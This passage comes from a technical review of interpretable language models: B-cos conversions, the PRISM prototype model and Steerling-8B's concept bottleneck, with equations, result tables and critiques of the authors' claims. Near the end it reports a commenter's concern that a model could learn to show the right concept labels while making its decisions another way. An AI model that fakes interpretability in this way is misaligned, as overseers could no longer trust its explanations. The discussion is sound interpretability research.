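| B-cos, conversion and fine-tuning together | 91.0% | 70.7 | 4,330 |
| Fine-tuning first, then conversion | 91.3% | 70.8 | 10,000 |
| Conversion and 5 passes of pretraining, then fine-tuning | 91.5% | 71.9 | 12,330 |
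| Conversion and 20 passes of pretraining, then fine-tuning | 92.9% | 75.0 | 37,000 |

The longest pretraining recovers about 60% of the lost accuracy and also improves the explanations, but it takes more than eight times as many steps. Accuracy was still rising between 10 and 20 passes, so longer pretraining might recover more.

Wang and colleagues also say that B-cos models converge faster than ordinary ones because they reach their best validation score in fewer steps, but that score is lower than the ordinary models' best. It would be more relevant to compare how many steps each model needs to reach the same accuracy, and B-cos BERT never reached 94% on IMDB.

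### Stronger alignment pressure

Raising $B$ widens the gap between well-aligned and poorly aligned units. If two units have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 with their inputs, the cosine factor is twice as large for the first unit at $B = 1.5$ and eight times as large at $B = 2.5$. A network repeats this in every layer, so a high $B$ leaves most tokens with contributions close to zero.

Wang and colleagues trained B-cos BERT on HateXplain with seven values of $B$ and averaged the results of three runs for each value. The *entropy* of an explanation measures how widely its contributions are spread over the tokens.

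| $B$ | Accuracy | Compre&shy;hensiveness | Pointing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 3.09 |
| 1.25 | 79.2 | 59.0 | 77.3 | 2.79 |
| 1.50 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 | 2.58 |
| 2.00 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 2.28 |
| 2.50 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 | 1.89 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, the spread of contributions falls from the equivalent of 22 equally important tokens at $B = 1$ to 13 at $B = 1.5$ and fewer than 7 at $B = 2.5$. Slight alignment pressure improves accuracy, probably because it makes the layers less linear, but more pressure makes the model too rigid.

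Comprehensiveness drops sharply at $B = 2.5$, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sparsity. When most tokens have contributions near zero, their order is almost arbitrary, and the test masks up to 90% of the tokens in that order. Another likely reason is that the model relies less on the words. About 60% of the HateXplain posts belong to the toxic class, and at $B = 2.5$ the model classifies far more posts as toxic and gives larger contributions to the start and end markers. Masking words can't change the part of a prediction that comes from those markers. This bias did not appear on AG News or IMDB, where the classes are balanced.

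### Reliance on single words

A model that uses fewer words may also rely too much on the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues counted how many HateXplain posts containing the word "black" each model classified as toxic.

| | Share of posts with "black" called toxic |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 49.02% |
| Ordinary BERT | 52.94% |
| B-cos BERT, $B = 1$ | 59.80% |
| B-cos BERT, $B = 1.5$ | 56.86% |
| B-cos BERT, $B = 2.5$ | 73.53% |

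All five percentages match whole numbers of posts out of 102, so the sample probably contained only 102 posts. If so, B-cos BERT with $B = 1.5$ classified only four more posts as toxic than ordinary BERT did, which could easily be chance, while the model with $B = 2.5$ classified 21 more as toxic. The share of posts classified as toxic is also higher at $B = 1$ than at $B = 1.5$, so there is good evidence of a harmful effect only under strong alignment pressure.

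One post complains that America is racist because people there think Asians are smarter than "blacks and hispanics". Its label is "not toxic", but all three B-cos models classified it as toxic, with 70% confidence at $B = 1$, 93% at $B = 1.5$ and almost 100% at $B = 2.5$. Most of the positive contributions came from the word "blacks". When Wang and colleagues replaced it with "whites", confidence in the toxic label dropped to 54%, 9% and 7%.

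Here the explanation correctly identified the word that caused the mistake, so someone checking the model could have found the problem by reading it. Wang and colleagues suggest that B-cos explanations could help people find and reduce such biases, but they did not test this. They recommend a $B$ between 1 and 2, and lower values when the training data may be biased or the language is varied.

Other explanations are harder to make sense of. In one post that the model correctly classified as not toxic, a username placeholder had a large contribution, probably because it occurs often in the data. In another, a racial slur counted as evidence that the post was not toxic.

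More generally, the contributions of individual words in a short phrase can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that "not good" usually gets a total contribution that fits its meaning, but the split between the two words varies from text to text. In an invented example, "not" and "good" might add −1.5 and +0.4 to "positive" in one review and −0.5 and −0.6 in another, for a total of −1.1 in both. A reader who looks only at "good" would draw opposite conclusions from the two reviews, so it is safer to add up a phrase's contributions before interpreting them.

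### From classifiers to next-token prediction

Wang and colleagues also converted two models that generate text, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters. They used a $B$ of only 1.1 because predicting text is more complex than sorting it into a few classes. They kept the last layer, which produces the logits, as an ordinary linear layer because it shares its parameters with the token embeddings. That layer's weights have no fixed length, and binary cross-entropy could have made them grow without limit, so Wang and colleagues used softmax cross-entropy instead. They then trained the converted models further on web text, using 500,000 sentences for GPT-2 and 4 million for Llama.

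Wang and colleagues report perplexities of 3.10 for GPT-2 before conversion and 3.04 after it, and 2.51 and 2.64 for Llama. These numbers are probably cross-entropies, because they are too low for perplexities. Hewitt's transformer, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, reached a perplexity of about 20 on similar text. If they are cross-entropies, GPT-2's perplexity fell from about 22 to 21, and Llama's rose from about 12 to 14. The original models did not get the same further training on this kind of text, so conversion probably worsens prediction more than this comparison shows.

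They explained a next-token prediction by asking why the model preferred one token to another. After "Katherine can't help", for example, the correct continuation is "herself" rather than "himself". Each logit is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens, so the difference between two logits is too, and "Katherine" should contribute most to it. They scored each explanation by the *reciprocal rank* of the word that determines the answer, which is 1 if the explanation ranks that word first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

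| Explanation | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, names | Llama, grammar | Llama, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Masking one token at a time | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| B-cos contributions | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The grammar examples come from nine sections of BLiMP. The examples with names are sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana" because an earlier sentence mentions Juana and Kristi. ALTI-Logit is a post-hoc method that traces contributions through the layers of a transformer. Wang and colleagues copied its scores from the paper that introduced it.

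B-cos only narrowly beats ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit does better on five of the nine grammar sections, including both sections on words like "herself" and "themselves", and B-cos makes up the difference mainly on agreement between words such as "this" and "sketch". The test also assumes that the models use the word a linguist would point to. On a section about words like "ever", the B-cos contributions for GPT-2 score 0.46, below the 0.61 of a random order. This could mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model relies on something else in the sentence.

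## PRISM: next-token prediction from a few learned prototypes

B-cos language models split each prediction among the earlier words, but knowing a word's contribution in one text doesn't help much in predicting its contribution in another. PRISM, the prototype language model that Ley and colleagues built at Harvard and Guide Labs, has parts that stay the same in every text. Like a prototype classifier, it compares its input with learned prototypes, but it does this at every position in a text and scores about 50,000 possible next tokens instead of a few classes.

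### Scoring 50,000 tokens

ProtoPNet stores a separate score for every combination of prototype and class. Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate in *PRISM*, an earlier account of the design, that a language model with 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens would need 100 million such scores. The largest PRISM model has 16,384 prototypes, so it would need more than 800 million scores, over half the number of parameters in the transformer. In a small experiment, a model with this kind of output layer also took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

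PRISM computes each prototype's token scores instead of storing them. A prototype $p_i$ is a vector of the same length as the hidden state, so multiplying it by the transformer's existing output matrix $W$ gives a score for every token, $Wp_i$. This list of scores is the prototype's *signature*, and it stays fixed once training ends. The prototypes are the only new parameters, and they add 26 million parameters to the largest model, or 1.7% of its size.

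### From the hidden state to the logits

The transformer works as usual up to its final hidden state $z_t$. PRISM then does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{t,i}$ between $z_t$ and every prototype $p_i$.
2. It replaces negative similarities with zero and keeps only the $k$ largest. These are the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$. (The model can also multiply all the similarities by a learned constant.)
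3. It adds up the weighted prototypes to get an approximation of the hidden state, $\hat z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,p_i$.
4. It computes the remainder, $r_t = z_t - \hat z_t$.

The logits are then

$$\ell_t = W z_t = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}} \alpha_{t,i}\,(Wp_i) + W r_t .$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), the model keeps two prototypes, and a token's row in $W$ is (1, 0.5). With three invented prototypes, the token's logit splits as follows:

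| Part | Similarity | Weight | Score for the token | Adds to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Prototype (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Prototype (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Remainder (1.2, 0.8) | | | | 1.6 |
| Total | | | | 5.0 |

Ley and Adebayo chose non-negative weights because they wanted explanations of the form "this looks like that", without relying on what the text does not look like. But signatures contain negative scores, so an active prototype can still lower a token's total score.

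The total is the logit an ordinary transformer would compute from the same hidden state, because the remainder makes up whatever the prototypes miss. Moving a prototype would change how the logit is split between the prototypes and the remainder, but it would not change the prediction. So as the equations stand, the prediction error can't train the prototypes, and other losses have to do it.

### The four losses

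PRISM's training loss is a weighted sum of the usual cross-entropy and three other terms. For $n$ positions in a batch and $K$ prototypes, these are

$$\mathcal{L}_{R_1} = -\frac1K\sum_{i}\max_{t} c_{t,i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{R_2} = -\frac1n\sum_{t}\max_{i} c_{t,i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RES}} = \frac1n\sum_t \lVert r_t\rVert^2 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ pulls each prototype towards its most similar hidden state in the batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. Ley and colleagues call these the clustering losses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RES}}$ keeps the remainder small. All three also train the transformer, which learns to produce hidden states that a few prototypes can describe.

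PRISM lacks ProtoPNet's projection step, so a prototype lies near real examples but not exactly on one. To find out what a prototype stands for, the researchers search the training text for the positions where its weight is highest. A language model then labels the prototype using those passages and the highest-scoring tokens in its signature. In an earlier version with 1.6 billion parameters, more than half of the prototypes dealt with word forms (about 35%) or grammatical phrasing (about 20%), and about 7% dealt with medical and biological language.

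### Completing a sentence from a children's story

Ley and colleagues illustrate the model with a sentence in the style of TinyStories, a dataset of short stories in simple English. A boy called Timmy has learned that a broken thing can still "be fixed with a little", and the model has to predict the next word. It gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and the researchers describe four of them:

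| Prototype | Their description | Tokens it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | Idioms and phrases | bit |
| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Abstract kinds of repair | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

"Bit" gets most of its support from the idiom prototype, while "help" gets contributions from both the practical action and social support prototypes. The training passages nearest to prototype 884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity, which fits its signature. The other twelve active prototypes and the remainder also affect these logits, and the paper's chart combines their contributions in a single column.

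### Experiments on the prototypes and the remainder

Ley and colleagues trained versions of a 124-million-parameter model on TinyStories to see how the clustering losses, the number of prototypes and the number of active prototypes affect the model. Coverage is the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state. The token rank is the position of the correct next token in the signatures of the active prototypes, averaged with more weight on the prototypes that contribute more to that token. A low rank means the main prototypes behind a prediction clearly favour the correct token.

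| Version | Cross-entropy | Coverage | Increase without the remainder | Increase without the prototypes | Token rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1,024 prototypes, 16 active) | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| No clustering losses | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 61.6 |
| Strong clustering losses | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 0.726 | 7.970 | 11.7 |
| 8 active | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
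| 64 active | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 8.412 | 8.1 |

The standard clustering losses increase coverage from 0.179 to 0.987 and raise perplexity by less than 1%. They also make the signatures more specific. In a story about a birthday cake, the top prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

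Removing the prototypes' contributions adds 8.076 to the cross-entropy, which makes the model almost as bad as one that guesses tokens at random. Ley and colleagues rightly conclude that the predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. But this increase is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, because it is almost as large in the version without clustering, where the prototypes resemble hardly any real hidden states. Removing the remainder adds 0.636 to the cross-entropy, which almost doubles the perplexity.

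With eight active prototypes, the signatures are the most specific, but the model depends more on the remainder. With 64, the remainder matters much less, but a reader has four times as many prototypes to examine as in the standard version, and each one is less informative about the token.

Some prototypes also seem to be active at almost every position. In the standard version, 26.8% of random pairs of positions share no active prototype, compared with 6.6% without the clustering losses. If the model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently, the figure would be about 78%. An explanation will therefore often include general-purpose prototypes that give little information about the particular sentence.

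### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an ordinary transformer that they had already trained on TinyStories. They kept the transformer fixed and trained only the prototypes and the output matrix, sometimes with a small adapter to adjust the final hidden state.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Share of support from prototypes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
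| Finished transformer, prototypes and output matrix trained | 1.227 | 0.683 | 0.358 |
| The same with an adapter | 1.248 | 0.671 | 0.359 |
| The same with an adapter, without $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ | 1.249 | 0.722 | 0.473 |
| PRISM trained from scratch | 1.251 | 0.941 | 0.987 |

The third column gives the prototypes' share of the positive contributions to the correct token's logit. In the converted models, this share is at most 0.722, and the prototypes are much further from real hidden states than the prototypes of a model trained from scratch.

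Ley and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer has to be trained together with its prototypes. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't rule out converting a finished model by training the whole network further. B-cos networks needed such training after conversion, and it greatly improved their explanations.

### Larger models

The researchers then trained PRISM and ordinary transformers with up to 1.6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The two datasets were FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and a part of the web dataset Nemotron-CC with added code and scientific text. The last two columns give average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

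| Data and model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron, 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

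On FineWeb-Edu, PRISM's perplexity is 10 to 14% higher than the ordinary model's at the three smaller sizes but only 5% higher at the largest. The settings also changed, so this doesn't show that the gap disappears with size. The three smaller models have 8,192 prototypes and use 256 for each token, whereas the largest has 16,384 and uses 32. An earlier 1.6B PRISM model that Ley and Adebayo trained on the same amount of data had a cross-entropy of 2.8368, compared with 2.7242 for the ordinary model. They describe this as within 5%, which is true of the cross-entropy, but the perplexity was 12% higher. The ordinary model's score stayed the same, so most of the improvement at this size came from better settings for PRISM.

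The 256 active prototypes also make predictions hard to interpret, since few people would read an explanation with 256 entries for a single token. The TinyStories example, which has only 16 entries, is much easier to read than explanations from the smaller FineWeb-Edu models would be.

On Nemotron, PRISM's perplexity was 15% higher than an ordinary model's. With more training, it fell to 15.59 after 40 billion tokens and 15.26 after 50 billion, so PRISM needed about five times as much text to match an ordinary model trained on 10 billion tokens. The ordinary model would presumably have improved with more text too.

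Ley and colleagues emphasize that PRISM's average accuracy is always within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary model's. But guessing would score about 36% on these tests, so the models' scores can differ only within a fairly narrow range. On Nemotron, the ordinary model scores 14 points above guessing and PRISM scores about 12 above.

The prototypes add little time or memory to each training step. The largest PRISM model processed text at 97% of the ordinary model's speed and used about 4% more memory.

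### Tracing predictions to training data

Ley and Adebayo first presented PRISM as a way to find the training data a prediction relies on. Their method looked up the active prototypes and returned the training passages nearest to each one. This takes almost no computation, but a passage can resemble a prototype without having had much effect on what the model learned.

The 2026 version uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would respond if one training example counted slightly more during training:

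$$I = g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}} .$$

$g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the loss on the prediction and on the training example. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. For a language model, $H$ is far too large to invert exactly. Finding the most influential examples also requires a gradient for every training example.

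Ley and colleagues reduce both burdens by considering only the influence that passes through the prototypes. They hold the remainder fixed in this calculation, because otherwise moving a prototype would not change the prediction at all. With the weights held fixed too, a training position affects only its few active prototypes. They can therefore store a short record of which prototypes were active, their weights, the token that came next and a summary of what the prototypes predicted. To answer a question about a new prediction, a program combines that prediction's gradient with the stored records, without running the model on the training data again.

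The clustering losses make $H$ easier to invert accurately. Prototypes that are often active together have linked effects, which makes the inverse sensitive to small errors. The *condition number* measures how much such errors can grow. For the matrix that describes these links, it fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering. This justifies an approximation that treats each prototype separately and needs less computation. In a test on TinyStories, the approximation with stored records kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5%.

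On the same 20 GB graphics card, this method was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of influence functions for ordinary networks. Without the stored records, it was only twice as fast, so most of the speedup comes from preparing the training data in advance.

Ordinary models can use stored records too. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, store compressed gradients and compare 1,000 predictions with 233,000 training examples in 7 seconds, while an earlier method that also stored gradients took 211 seconds. But gradients are large, and compressing them loses information. Ley and colleagues found that EK-FAC gradients, when randomly compressed to the size of PRISM's records, kept less of the useful ranking than those records did. LoRIF compresses gradients more carefully, so PRISM's advantage over the best methods for ordinary models may be smaller.

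The PRISM paper checks accuracy by comparing PRISM's rankings with EK-FAC's on five test passages, and finds substantial overlap. It treats EK-FAC as a strong reference rather than the truth, with good reason. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write that EK-FAC scores "only correlate modestly" with the effects of retraining models on different data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets influence scores for neural networks as the response to giving a training sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen without it.

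Retraining PRISM without selected examples would be a stronger test, and Ley and colleagues list it as future work. It would also include effects that their method leaves out, because changing the training data would change the transformer and therefore which prototypes become active.

### Suppressing sexual content

Because each prototype adds a fixed signature to the logits, people can change the model's behaviour without training it again. Ley and colleagues tried to stop the 1.6B model from writing sexual content. They compared the prototypes' highest-scoring tokens with a list of keywords, which identified 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. Then they changed the logits to

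$$\ell_t^{\text{new}} = \ell_t - 5\sum_{i\,\in\,S}\tilde\alpha_{t,i}\,(Wp_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of 86 prototypes and $\tilde\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight of each prototype before the model discards all but the top $k$. Subtracting an active prototype's contribution once would remove it. Subtracting it five times makes the prototype count four times as strongly in the opposite direction.

The researchers generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without this change, and asked another language model to rate the sexual content of each from 0 to 2. The average rating fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Of the 555 texts that originally scored 2, 475 dropped to 0 and the rest to 1. Ratings of writing quality stayed at about 1.0 out of 2. When the researchers subtracted the contributions 20 times instead of five, almost no sexual content remained, but the writing became much worse.

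The quality ratings measured fluency and coherence, not whether the text still suited the prompt. In one example, a sentence that began by mentioning explicit content continued with camera settings and portrait mode. The keyword search also caught prototypes for ordinary language about gender, including one whose top tokens were "woman", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian", so the change may suppress harmless discussion of these subjects. Because the researchers chose prototypes by their top tokens, subtracting the signatures has much the same effect as making a list of words less likely. A comparison with penalizing those words directly would show how much the prototypes add.

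A small correction based on the active prototypes also improved the model's answers to test questions. The correction was learned for each of four tests from separate training questions, without changing the model. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The same procedure raised it by only 0.3 points with a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained on a finished model to rebuild its hidden states from a few directions at a time. More than half of PRISM's total gain came from one test, and the correction did not consistently help on questions with two options, such as yes-or-no questions.

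These corrections are easy to inspect. When the model predicted that an incandescent bulb produces more "white light" than an LED, the correction weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat".

### Prototypes at the last layer only

Ley and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM explains only the last step of the computation. The sum shows which prototypes supported a token, but not what in the text made those prototypes active. It also covers one token at a time, so tracing a whole paragraph to its source documents would require a way to combine the results for its tokens.

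One PRISM prototype is active after "The Riverwalk in San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order, although the Riverwalk is in San Antonio. Because its signature is fixed, this prototype always adds more to "Francisco" than to "Antonio", so the model can predict the right city only if other prototypes or the remainder make up the difference. The transformer would have to connect the Riverwalk with San Antonio in earlier layers, which PRISM does not split into parts. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes inside those layers as well, so that a reader could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones.

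## Steerling-8B: predictions routed through labelled concepts

Researchers label a PRISM prototype after training, by looking up the passages nearest to it. Guide Labs instead wrote the labels for its model, Steerling-8B, before training the model to use them. With 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B is the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*.

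Guide Labs designed and trained the model and produced all the results on its labels, steering, scaling and benchmarks. The company also has a commercial interest in these results, because the model powers Clarity, a platform that Plant and Guo (2026) announced in *Introducing Clarity*.

The design extends the *concept bottleneck model*, an older kind of classifier that first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include a red head or a long beak. The classifier then predicts the class from these estimates alone, usually with a weighted sum. Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as the correct class. Later versions for generative models added unlabelled concepts, because no list covers everything in the input.

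### The concept module

Steerling-8B's transformer computes a hidden state $h$ as usual. Two small networks, $f$ and $g$, then turn it into activations between 0 and 1:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)).$$

The vector $k$ has an entry for each of 33,732 *known concepts*, which have labels. The vector $u$ has an entry for each of 101,196 *unknown concepts*, which the model forms during training without labels. Each concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, that stays the same in every context. The model adds up these vectors and computes the remainder:

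$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u .$$

The logit of token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y .$$

In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones enter the sums. This table splits the logit of "oven" in a recipe for bread, with invented numbers:

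| Part | Activation | Score for "oven" | Adds to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: home baking | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept: instructional tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 5.5 |

As in PRISM, the remainder contains whatever the other parts miss, so the sum is exact for any set of concept vectors. Training has to make the split into parts meaningful.

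### Training the concepts

The training labels apply to *chunks*, which are passages of about 150 tokens in ordinary web text. A label indicates that a concept appears somewhere in the chunk but not where. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine a concept's activations $k_{c,t}$ over the chunk's tokens into one probability that it appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

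(The product covers only the tokens that training has hidden from the model.) With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this probability with the label $y_c$, which is 1 or 0, and averages over all $n$ known concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac1n\sum_c \Big[y_c\log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big].$$

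One strong activation can satisfy a positive label, but so can many weak ones. For example, 75 tokens with activations of only 0.02 give a probability of 0.78. The loss therefore doesn't teach the model which words express the concept.

Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002. A low loss is easy to achieve because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk, so predicting "absent" is nearly always right. In the company's test of its labelling program, chunks had about eight labels each. With that many labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. This matches the reported loss to three decimal places, so the reported figure is weak evidence of how well Steerling-8B detects concepts.

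The unknown concepts have two further losses. The first trains them to reproduce what is left of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the concepts on the chunk's label list. The second penalizes correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

Dropout discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly switching off 10% of it during training, and 30% in the later stages. Removing the remainder would force everything through the concepts, but the company kept it because removing it made the model worse in a small-scale trial.

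Early in training, the model also uses the true labels in place of its own estimates. This gives the estimates time to improve and makes it harder for them to carry information beyond what is in the labels. The share of true labels falls to zero by the end of training, because no labels exist for text the model has yet to write.

### Why the model fills in masked words

Steerling-8B is a *masked diffusion model*. It learns to restore tokens replaced by a special mask token during training, rather than always predicting the next token. It writes in blocks that each start as 64 masks. Madsen and colleagues chose this design because it gives the model a trained baseline for a missing token. Steerling-8B has seen masked text throughout its training, so replacing a word with a mask and measuring the change in a logit is a fairer test of the word's effect than deleting the word from an ordinary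 model's input.

In practice, they estimate these effects with integrated gradients, along a path from the mask's embedding to the word's. The model was trained on words and masks but never on a blend of the two, so only the ends of this path are states it was trained on. They describe the points in between that way too. Replacing the word directly would avoid these blends.

For its third kind of explanation, Guide Labs promises in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), to trace any token to its training data, but the method only retrieves passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not establish influence, and they say the search should use the model's own representations. However, their index contains vectors from a separate embedding model, and another small network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states to match them.

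### Writing 33,000 labels

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built one with a system it calls Atlas:

1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. A language model wrote free-form tags for each chunk, such as "fishing-techniques" for a passage about a cartoon. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent.
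3. A language model gave each remaining cluster a short label and a one-sentence description. The team merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts, and added short lists for tone, demographic references and topics related to AI alignment.
4. They trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on the 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The labels from the last step are noisy. When a language model rated how clearly the assigned concepts were present in new chunks, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts directly from the first model's tags averaged 3.50.

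A language model can also invent a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, so the team tested the labels on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words $w$ with the highest *lift*,

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

which are the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these lists. They named each concept and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognizable one. Of their 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were lower.

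In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| A person in the first round | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The result is good evidence that the naming method works. The language model had named clusters of tags without seeing these word lists, while the people had based their concept names on the lists. But the study covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts. It compared labels with words in the training text, so it doesn't show whether Steerling-8B's internal variables match the labels.

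### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define a model as inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help compute the output | The concept module sits between the hidden state and the logits |
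| Agreement | The contributions predict the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$ | The logits are linear in the concept activations |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Masked training text, and later some practice at steering |
| Interpretation | The label correctly describes what the variable encodes | Labelled training text and the concept loss |
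| Coverage | The variables account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Dropout on the remainder and the loss that trains the unknown concepts to replace it |

The first three conditions make up *causal faithfulness*, which means the numbers correctly predict the effects of interventions. The other two make up *semantic faithfulness*, which means the labels are right and cover enough of the prediction to be useful. A model can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. If the variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, its contributions may correctly predict the effect of every intervention while the label misleads the reader.

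The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the whole network, and it doesn't set values for $\xi$ and $\zeta$. Agreement is exact when someone changes a concept's activation and keeps the remainder at its old value. In the bread example, setting the activation of "home baking" to zero in this way lowers the logit of "oven" by exactly 1.8. If the model recomputed the remainder, the remainder would grow by the same amount and cancel the edit.

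In *Steerling-8B*, a LessWrong comment on the release post, the user simulus doubts that the labelled concepts have a causal effect on the model's decisions. Simulus worries that the concept loss rewards the model for looking interpretable, since a model could learn to activate the right labels while making its decisions some other way. In the model's equations, every active concept adds its vector to the hidden state, which partly answers the objection. But the unknown concepts and the remainder could still supply most of a prediction, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of each prediction comes from the labelled concepts.

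### The share of the labelled concepts

The company measures coverage with *concept contribution*. If the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder add $d_k$, $d_u$ and $d_\varepsilon$ to a logit, concept contribution is

$$\frac{|d_k| + |d_u|}{|d_k| + |d_u| + |d_\varepsilon|},$$

averaged over predictions on text the model did not train on. It was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a further 150 billion tokens that Guide Labs calls mid-training, and 0.893 after fine-tuning on instructions. The remainder therefore accounts for between 11% and 15% of the total by this measure.

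The known and unknown concepts together account for the other 85 to 89%, and the measure does not separate them. In the bread example, concept contribution is 87%, but the labelled concepts supply only 36% of the logit. Guide Labs writes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This is an overstatement, because the remainder bypasses the concepts and three-quarters of the concepts started without labels.

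Taking absolute values can also make the concepts look more important than they are. If the known concepts add 6 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 6 and the remainder adds 1, concept contribution is 92%. But the known and unknown concepts cancel out, so the final logit of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

Another measure checks the labels against Steerling-8B itself. For a random sample of known concepts, a language model rated how well the label matched the tokens that the concept's vector favours most. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. The same language model had written the labels, so a check by people would be more convincing.

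### Steering towards a concept

To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's vector to length 1, which gives $e_c$, and adds it to the hidden states of the masked positions in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c .$$

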